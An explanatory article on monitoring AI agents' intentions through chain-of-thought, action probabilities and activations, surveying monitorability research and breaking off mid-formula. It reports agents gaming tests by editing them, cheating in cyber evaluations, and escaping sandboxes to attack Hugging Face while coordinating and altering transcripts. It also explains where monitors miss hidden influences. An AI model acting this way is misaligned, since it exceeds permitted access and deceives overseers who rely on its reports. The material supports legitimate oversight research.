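# Monitoring what an AI agent intends separately from what it says

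## What separates an agent's words, its actions and its intentions?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. The model receives a task, then repeatedly writes text, calls a tool and receives the result, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. An agent with access to real systems can do damage before a person reads the log, so developers run monitors alongside it. A monitor is usually another AI model that reviews the agent's work and scores how suspicious it looks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, noted in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors.

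Some monitors read only the agent's tool calls and outputs. Others read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes both practices, and their combination, as common. A plan may appear in the chain of thought before the agent carries it out, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) proposed reading it for "the intent to misbehave". But the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that drive its actions. Two other kinds of evidence are the probabilities the model assigns to its possible actions and the internal numbers from which it computes both the text and those probabilities.

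### One step of a coding agent

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates. Eleven of the project's twelve automated tests pass, but the one that covers leap years fails. The agent can repair the function, or it can edit the test so that it passes. Either way, all twelve tests then pass, and a reviewer who looks only at the result cannot tell which the agent did.

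Editing a sound test to get a pass is a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work that the score stands for. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, called reward hacking a growing problem with agents. Test edits are awkward to monitor because they are sometimes right, for example when the person who wrote the test got the leap-year rule wrong.

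The step begins when the program that runs the agent sends the model a prompt containing the task, the relevant files and the error message. The model breaks this into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The first several hundred tokens are reasoning, which might include a remark that the function ignores century years or that the test looks too strict. The next tokens form a tool call, which names a file and a change to it. The program makes the change, runs the tests and puts the result into the next prompt.

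A monitor needs only a transcript to read an agent's words, but that transcript can contain different kinds of text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw reasoning, a summary that a provider releases in its place, and the explanation that the user sees. A monitor that works from summaries loses part of the signal, because a summary may leave out hesitation and backtracking and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

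The action distribution, meaning the probabilities the agent gives to each action open to it at one step, is harder to get. Before the agent has written any reasoning, its chance of editing the test is

$$P(\text{edit} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{edit} \mid \text{prompt}, c)$$

where *c* runs over every chain of thought the model might write. Nobody can add up that sum directly, because there are far too many chains. An overseer can estimate it by running the step many times from the same saved state and counting. If 30 runs out of 100 end in an edited test, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Rare actions need many more runs: something the agent does once in a thousand tries will fail to appear in 100 runs about nine times out of ten. Once a particular chain of thought is on the page, an overseer who can see the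 model's output probabilities can skip the sampling and multiply together the probabilities of the tokens that spell out a given tool call. So this signal needs either output probabilities or permission to rerun the agent. An ordinary transcript offers neither, since it records a single draw.

Reading an agent's activations requires access to the model itself, which the developer has, as does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. An overseer can record activations while the agent runs, or recompute them later by feeding the transcript back through the same model, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. Recomputing them is possible only while someone can still run the model. In July 2026, agents on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research,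 a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR found the agents had altered roughly 7% of those it evaluated, all in small ways. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. As far as the published reports show, nobody had read the model's internals during the incident, so the evidence in them was lost.

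By late October, OpenAI had listed activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Activation probes are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Outsiders still need a developer's invitation to examine its monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer to test its claims about its monitors.

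### What "intent" can mean for a model

The word "intent" seems to imply a mind, and many machine-learning researchers avoid it for that reason. Monitoring intent doesn't require assuming a mind, but it does require a testable definition. At least three definitions are possible, and they require different evidence.

One account treats intent as a disposition to act that holds across conditions. A single edited test might be an accident of sampling, but if the agent also edits failing tests in other projects, in other programming languages and when the task is worded differently, the tendency belongs to the agent rather than the prompt. The natural evidence for this kind of intent is the distribution of the agent's actions across many conditions.

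Intent can also mean a decision that the activations encode before the agent carries it out. In a weak sense, this requires only that an observer can predict the action from the activations. In a strong sense, the activation pattern must also help cause the action, so that changing the pattern changes what the agent does. A pattern can predict an action without contributing to it. For example, activations that represent "this test is hard" might precede most of the agent's edits without causing any of them.

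The remaining sense concerns goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention *with which* an agent acts. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have had no reason to start the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still have had one if the car had been certain to be wrecked anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he foresaw that he would. Steps towards a goal also count as intended, so a robot that resists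 shutdown in order to finish fetching coffee intends to resist shutdown.

The mathematics puts this into a causal graph with chance events, a decision and a utility *U* that the agent maximises. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set *Y* when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set will do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if everything in *Y* still turned out as it does under π. The requirement that *Y* be as small as possible keeps out side effects. (The full definition also restricts *Y* to particular circumstances, because an agent can intend an outcome in one situation and merely get lucky in another.)

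This suggests an experiment for the coding agent, in which the test run passes whatever the agent does. If the agent now leaves the leap-year test alone, its reason for editing the test was to get a passing run. If it still rewrites the test, wanting a passing run does not fully explain the edit, and the agent may have been correcting a test that was wrong. Outside the experiment, both intentions can produce the same edit, so a monitor that sees only actions would have trouble telling them apart.

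Nobody can look up a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses a best policy each time an outcome is fixed and switches only for a strict gain. They tested the behavioural version on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

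These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts, and one gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user bomb-making. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence either made the model recognise what the text was or shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and being harmless. The coding experiment has the same weakness, because an agent told that its tests will pass regardless may behave differently simply because the information is odd. Ward and colleagues also set aside intentions for the future, whereas a monitor meant to stop an edit needs evidence of the decision before the tool call goes out.

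### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning describes the process that produced the action. In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg asked how researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness in language-processing systems. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a biasing cue, such as worked examples whose right answer was always option A, could change a model's answer even though its chain of thought did not mention the cue. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied widely between tasks.

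*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet translate a model's internal computation into a line of reasoning to compare with the text. This is one reason much recent work studies monitorability instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) accepts that actions or activations might provide monitorability too, but adds that it has so far also relied on the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for that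 reliance: in its tests, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions.

A monitor can fail even when the model's internal activity supports its stated reasoning. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security holes in code. They found a direction in its activations that tracked whether the model's reasoning identified a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence, though statistically borderline, that the stated step was connected to the answer. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas answering "correct" every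 time would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a confident account of a buffer overflow that could not happen. The result implies that better reasoning traces would not have fixed this jury's errors. It does not imply that monitors will miss a plan to tamper with a test, since judging a security analysis is probably harder than noticing such a plan.

A chain of thought can become less faithful and still be useful for monitoring. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to reason in fewer tokens. They measured faithfulness by how much the chain of thought helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the chain of thought and 80% with it, the chain of thought closes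 a third of the gap to 100% and scores 33%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Yet except under very heavy compression, a monitor reading only the chain of thought could still mostly detect when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had changed an answer.

Most of the lost faithfulness came from models becoming less consistent, which made their answers harder to predict. On a diabetes task, one shortened model still named glucose as the main risk factor for prediabetic patients, although its answers no longer reliably followed glucose. That text would mislead a reader about how the model decides, but a monitor could still detect undue influence.

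### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe a monitor that raises alarms. Recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose the coding agent runs 1,000 times and cheats on the tests in 20 of them. A monitor that flags 16 of those 20 runs and 49 of the 980 honest ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, but only about one in four of its 65 alarms is real. If the agent cheated a tenth as often, the same monitor would produce about thirty false alarms for every real one.

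Some researchers combine both rates into one number. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a measure from Guan and colleagues that, in its simplest form, multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases the monitor does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The monitor above scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone must choose the score that triggers an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates a detector's scores without depending on that threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two dishonest runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a dishonest run with an honest one. The dishonest run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6,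 or about 0.83.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores five of 100 honest runs above every dishonest run and the other 95 below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.95. But if reviewers can tolerate only one false alarm per 100 honest runs, they must set the threshold above the scores of all the dishonest runs, so the monitor catches none of them.

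## How much does the chain of thought reveal to a monitor?

A CoT monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, with or without its actions, and produces a score. In experiments from January 2026, METR asked agents to complete an ordinary software task while discreetly doing a second, unrelated one. The monitor's prompt contained the ordinary task, the transcript and a list of things to look for, such as backdoors or unrelated work disguised as part of the task. The monitor then gave a probability that the agent was pursuing something else.

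METR also ran each agent on the ordinary tasks alone and set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of these innocent runs. For one agent-monitor pair, the threshold was 0.12, so the monitor could flag a run it had rated as probably innocent. These thresholds are imprecise because 5% of 120 innocent runs is only six runs.

In the leap-year example, the monitor would receive the agent's reasoning, the request to fix the function and perhaps the edit. If the agent had written that it could not find the bug and would change the expected value instead, the monitor should give the run a high score. If the agent had worked out from the calendar rules that the test was wrong, the same edit should get a low score. The developer decides what happens after an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists blocking the response, replacing it with a safer action and reviewing it in more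 depth as options. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only makes the agent retry the step, which may add little work.

### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

The main argument for expecting the chain of thought to be revealing is based on how transformers compute, and nearly all leading models are transformers. For each token, a transformer runs through its layers once, from first to last. A layer can use what earlier layers computed for this token and the ones before it, but a later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

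This shows only that the text contains information the model uses. A model could in principle give its words private meanings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that current models don't do this by default, because they learned language from human writing and mostly use it as people do. If so, a model has to reason in text on a sufficiently hard task, and people can normally understand what it writes. Many of the most dangerous things an agent might do, such as secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, probably require this kind of written reasoning, though this is still an open question.

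Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding the final result, so training puts less pressure on the chain of thought than on the final answer to look acceptable. In tests, models that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack". METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model with memory and planning. The chain of thought can leave out much of the model's reasoning and still reveal a plan that the agent is working out there.

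These two reasons for trusting the text are not equally strong. An agent can change one number in a test file without much reasoning, so a monitor for test edits depends on the agent's habit of thinking out loud, which the agent could lose. In such cases, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of innocence. Even on a hard task, the agent might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. As models get better at reasoning without text, fewer tasks will require them to write their reasoning down.

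### What the text has to contain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Call the prompt *X*, the chain of thought *Z* and the model's output *O*. Let *Y* be the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats on its tests. The conditional mutual information between reasoning and output is

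$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z)$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, a reader learns nothing about the output from the reasoning that the prompt had not already revealed.

The benefit of monitoring the reasoning, δ, is a difference between two accuracies. One belongs to the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, the other to the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

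$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

so the reasoning can help only if it contains information about the property itself. Since *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output in their model, the information in the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}$$

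Neither term on the right can be negative, so if *I(O;Z|X)* is zero, both terms are zero and the monitor gains nothing by reading the reasoning. A positive value does not guarantee a gain, because all of the information may be in the second term.

Suppose the coding agent either repairs the function or edits the test, and either adds a comment or doesn't, with all four outcomes equally likely. If the chain of thought reveals only whether the agent will add a comment, it carries one bit of information about the output but none about whether the agent will edit the test. Even the best monitor will then predict test edits correctly only half the time, no better than it could from the prompt alone. If the chain of thought instead reveals whether the agent will edit the test, it still carries one bit, but the best monitor is always right. So when a task requires reasoning, the chain of thought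 must carry information about the output, but that information may not be about what the monitor is looking for.

Two features of this model limit what it implies about intent. *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output, so it cannot distinguish an edit made to cheat from an identical edit made to correct a mistake. The model also compares the CoT monitor with one that sees only the prompt. An ideal monitor of the output would not need the reasoning, so in practice reasoning helps an action-only monitor because it comes before the action or is easier to understand.

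Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. An *information gap* means that the monitor misjudges what this agent will do after this reasoning. An *elicitation error* means that the monitor would misclassify the output even if it knew what the output was. Anwar and colleagues measure both as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which express how far one probability distribution is from another, and show that

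$$\text{loss of accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}$$

An agent that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, because the same model produces and predicts the output, but it can still make elicitation errors. Anwar and colleagues expect these errors to outweigh information gaps for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. In one example from METR's transcripts, a GPT-4o monitor noticed that an agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security holes, but decided that this could be part of the assigned task.

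*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) divides the failures slightly differently. The text may omit the relevant information or present it in a form that readers cannot follow, or the monitor may make the wrong prediction even when the information is stated clearly. Omission is the most serious, because even a better monitor cannot recover information that is not there.

### Measuring monitorability

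The most extensive set of tests is the one that Guan and colleagues built for *Monitoring Monitorability*. It contains three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint that points to one answer, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change influenced the model.
- Process tests ask which steps the model took, such as whether it applied a particular theorem, on problems that have only a few known solutions.
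- Outcome-property tests ask about something researchers can check in the output, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

The overall score, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues borrowed, is recall multiplied by the true-negative rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag.

Recall is hard to calculate for an intervention test, because nobody can tell whether the hint caused any particular answer. The solution, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, is to estimate a minimum from many runs. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and *p*₀ the share that give it anyway. The hint must then have influenced at least a fraction

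$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the hinted answers. If the monitor detects the influence in a fraction π of them, its recall counts as π/*R*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the model chooses the hinted answer in 50% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint influenced at least 60% of those answers, so a monitor that detects it in 30% of them has a recall of 0.5.

True negatives are also hard to identify, because a hint may have an influence even when the model chooses another answer. Bürger and colleagues therefore leave the true-negative rate out of their own score.

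*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that frontier reasoning models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across the tests by Guan and colleagues. Longer chains of thought tended to be easier to monitor.

Any such score depends on both the agent and the monitor. A low score may mean that the agent's reasoning is obscure or that the monitor is weak. METR's results suggest that the monitor matters a lot, since monitors built on more capable models caught more side tasks. GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability of 0 to a run in which the agent downloaded a tool for finding security holes, a side task that a GPT-5 monitor almost always caught. A developer could therefore report better monitorability by changing only the monitor.

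Some studies try to separate how much a chain of thought reveals from how well the monitor reads it. Emmons and colleagues have a language model rate the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) keeps each chain of thought fixed and varies only whether the monitor knows the reference answer, so any difference in how well the monitor finds reasoning errors must come from the monitor.

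### Does reasoning add anything to actions?

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early comparison in which GPT-4o monitored a stronger reasoning model while it trained on coding tasks. The monitor was far more effective when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and an actions-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed. OpenAI expected the difference to grow as agents take on more complex work. A bug planted in 10,000 lines of code is hard to find by reading the code, but much easier to find if the agent's reasoning mentions planting it.

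METR compared monitors that could see an agent's reasoning with monitors that could not. Against GPT-5, the average catch rate rose from 52% with the reasoning hidden to 80% with it visible. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 72% to 78%. These figures count only runs in which the agent completed its side task, and they include a July 2026 correction that roughly halved the benefit METR had first reported for GPT-5. The benefit may be smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because Claude's actions alone revealed the side task so often that fewer cases were left to catch.

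The experiment was small, with six ordinary tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to hide what they were doing. Some side tasks left almost no evidence outside the reasoning. For example, an agent could count the fruits in a list without using a tool, then write a single number in a notes file. Most of the GPT-5 monitors' failures were on runs like these, where even a very capable reader of the actions might have found little evidence. Long chains of thought sometimes exceeded the input limits of older monitors, and METR gave those runs a score of 0.

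The same pattern appears in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026). Access to the agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent mentioned its side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The study's main monitors still read only actions, because an agent's reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful.

If reasoning helps mainly when the actions are ambiguous, an average over all cases can badly misstate its value. In one experiment in *A False Average* (2026), three agents cheated on coding tasks in 127 runs, and a monitor that saw only the actions caught 126. A monitor that also saw the reasoning could have scored almost perfectly on those runs even if the reasoning had been worthless. A more informative evaluation would count only cheats that the actions alone do not reveal, such as an edit to a test that might really have been wrong.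 Even with a looser definition of such cheats, the experiment produced only 16, too few to estimate how often a CoT monitor would catch them.

### Influences that never reach the text

Scott Emmons and others argued in a 2025 paper that earlier monitoring failures involved tasks the model could do without a chain of thought. The model might have settled on its answer first and then written a justification for it. If so, monitoring should work when the model needs the chain of thought to do the task.

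Bürger and colleagues looked for failures that this could not explain. They gave hard prediction problems to four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. In one task, a model diagnosed thyroid disease from details such as a patient's age, sex and laboratory results. They compared answers with and without particular details and found that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and another clinical attribute at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

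The explanation is that a model may need text for one part of a task and not for the part the monitor cares about. For example, it might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers. Bürger and colleagues accordingly distinguish four levels of necessity:

| Level | What the model needs the chain of thought for |
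|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing: it may be able to answer without it |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for |
| 3 | Processing that property over many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it |

The researchers found monitoring failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 if the model must devote enough steps to the property, but this is still a hypothesis.

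These models omitted something, but the experiment does not show that they were trying to conceal it. A patient's sex may also be reasonable to consider in a diagnosis. The method reveals influence only across many runs, so it cannot identify which chain of thought was incomplete. Still, the result shows that a monitor can miss what matters even when a task needs reasoning. A general tendency to take shortcuts could shape a long debugging session without ever appearing in the text, while an elaborate plan to cheat and cover it up would be more likely to need writing out, at least in part.

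Duzan and Stickland found a similar weakness in seven reasoning models, including several Claude models. Their tasks were everyday choices, numerical ratings, multiple-choice questions and open-ended coding. In each, they added an irrelevant detail that changed what the model did. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In a matching version, the user told the model to act on that detail and conceal having done so. Monitoring was unusually easy because the researchers told the monitor exactly which detail to look for.

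When the prompt contained an instruction to conceal, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behaviour, because the instruction tended to show up in the reasoning. When the same detail was only a passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower in a third. On Guan and colleagues' measure, the score for passing remarks was 0.81 in coding but only 0.16 to 0.49 in the other tasks. Ordinary instructions that a developer might add to reduce bias reduced detection further. In the everyday choices, they cut it from 16% to 5%, while the remark still influenced the model.

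Duzan and Stickland also tested whether a monitor detects more when a model has to reason in text. They split the fact connecting an airline with the misconduct into a chain of links scattered through the prompt, and confirmed that the models could follow the chain only when they reasoned. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the necessity argument as a tendency, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

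These results are a reason to be cautious about METR's catch rates. METR told its agents to pursue a side task without alerting an observer, and the agents often discussed that instruction. A monitor may do worse when an agent misbehaves without being told to.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. Other models sometimes considered whether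 an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI found these cases with a monitor that read both reasoning and actions, and it treats its counts as minimums. Its definition of cheating covers any action that breaks the rules or goes beyond the scope of the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. When asked afterwards, models sometimes described such actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In those cases the models may not have intended to cheat, so a monitor that read only their reasoning could easily have missed that they broke the rules.

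### The Hugging Face incident

During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents wrote a good deal about what they were doing, but no chain-of-thought monitor was reading it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

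Some of the reasoning was plain enough for almost any monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that noted it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, then added, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations involved. In its technical report, published in August, OpenAI stated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

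The quoted reasoning makes this plausible, but no outside investigator has confirmed it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the METR and Redwood Research investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. For its own review of the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the behaviours involved, so a monitor without those improvements might have missed more.

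In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters objects that spotting misconduct in a single run is different from raising useful alarms across millions of them. The ExploitGym experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents. At the 5% false-positive rate METR used in its tests, every 10,000 harmless runs would produce 500 false alarms, so a monitor that pages a security team needs a much lower rate.

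An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the shared server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Under procedures it has since adopted, OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most serious CoT alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders also need an accurate record, and METR found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts it reviewed.

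## What can be learned from the probabilities an agent gives to its possible actions?

Bürger and colleagues compared a model's answers over many runs, and this comparison, rather than the model's chains of thought, showed that a patient's sex had influenced its diagnoses. An overseer can study an agent's actions in the same way. Suppose the coding agent repairs the date function, its reasoning shows nothing suspicious and a reviewer approves the change. If the agent edits the leap-year test instead in 40 of 100 reruns, the repair was partly luck, and a company that gives the agent a thousand similar tasks should expect about 400 edited tests.

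Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the reasoning the agent has written so far and *a* an action. The action distribution π(*a* | *x*, *z*) gives the probability of each action at that point. It shows how likely the alternatives were, which a log of the chosen action does not. An overseer who recomputes it as *z* grows can see where in the reasoning the probabilities changed.

### Forcing an action or sampling the rest

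One way to estimate the distribution is to cut the reasoning short and make the model act at once. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes how this works for multiple-choice questions. The researchers stop the chain of thought at some point, ask for the final answer and read the model's raw score, or logit, for each of the four options. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

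$$\pi(a \mid x, z) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

where ℓₐ is the score for option *a* and the sum runs over all the options. This takes very little computation, but it works only when the possible actions form a short list.

One can also estimate the probability of an action by rerunning the agent repeatedly from the same point and counting how often it takes that action. This works for any kind of action, but each sample requires generating a full continuation.

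Forcing an action shows what the agent would do if it had to act now, while sampling estimates what it will do once it has finished reasoning. Suppose the coding agent has just written that it should check the rule for century years. Forced to act, it might edit the test 70% of the time. If it keeps reasoning, it might do the check and find the bug, and so edit the test only 10% of the time. A monitor deciding whether to interrupt the agent needs the second number. The difference between the two numbers shows how much the remaining reasoning affects what the agent does.

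Sampled probabilities also stay the same on average as the agent reasons. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of editing the test. Its next sentence may raise or lower that chance, but the average over all the sentences it might write, weighted by how likely each one is, must still be 30%. A sentence that raises the chance to 80% therefore makes the edit more likely than it would be, on average, after the other sentences the agent might have written. Probabilities from forced actions don't have to average out this way, so they can drift steadily in one direction as the reasoning goes on.

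### How far reasoning moves the choice

Total variation distance measures how different two distributions *p* and *q* are:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no actions in common. To measure the effect of reasoning, let *p* be the distribution when the agent must act straight from the prompt and *q* the distribution after it has reasoned.

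Suppose the coding agent can only edit the test or repair the function, and its chance of editing the test is 0.60 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. The chance of repairing the function falls from 0.40 to 0.38, so the distance is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02, and the reasoning barely affected the choice. If a second agent's chance of editing the test rises from 0.05 to 0.62, the distance is 0.57, and the reasoning made that choice much more likely. Both agents end up equally likely to edit the test, and they might write the same justification. But the first agent was inclined to edit the test before it wrote anything, so its reasoning is unlikely to show why. Whatever made the second agent likely to edit the test happened while it was writing.

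A small distance can be misleading if *q* is an average over many chains of thought. Suppose half of the chains make the edit certain and the other half reduce its probability to 0.24. The average is 0.62, only 0.02 from the agent's starting probability, even though every chain changed that probability by at least 0.36. Calculating the distance for each chain and then averaging the distances is safer.

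Small distances are also hard to measure by sampling. With 100 runs in each condition, the difference between 0.60 and 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing that to 0.01 would take nearly 5,000 runs in each condition. Since the formula ignores the direction of a difference, noise adds to the estimate. Two sets of 100 runs from an agent whose reasoning had no effect would still appear about 0.055 apart on average. Reading the probabilities directly from forced actions avoids this sampling noise.

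### Acting against what the model represents

An agent can choose a bad action because it misunderstands its situation, because it wants the wrong thing, or because it fails to act on what it knows and wants. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations in a small grid world. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole 9 × 9 map, drawn in text, but no record of its earlier moves. It then reasoned and chose to move left, right, up or down.

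The researchers trained probes to estimate from the model's activations where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They treated the result as the agent's belief about the state *s*. They then inferred how much the agent valued each state from the moves it made, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Let *Q(s, a)* be the inferred value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*, and let **E** be the average over the states the agent might believe it is in. The expected regret of the action the agent actually took, *aₜ*, is

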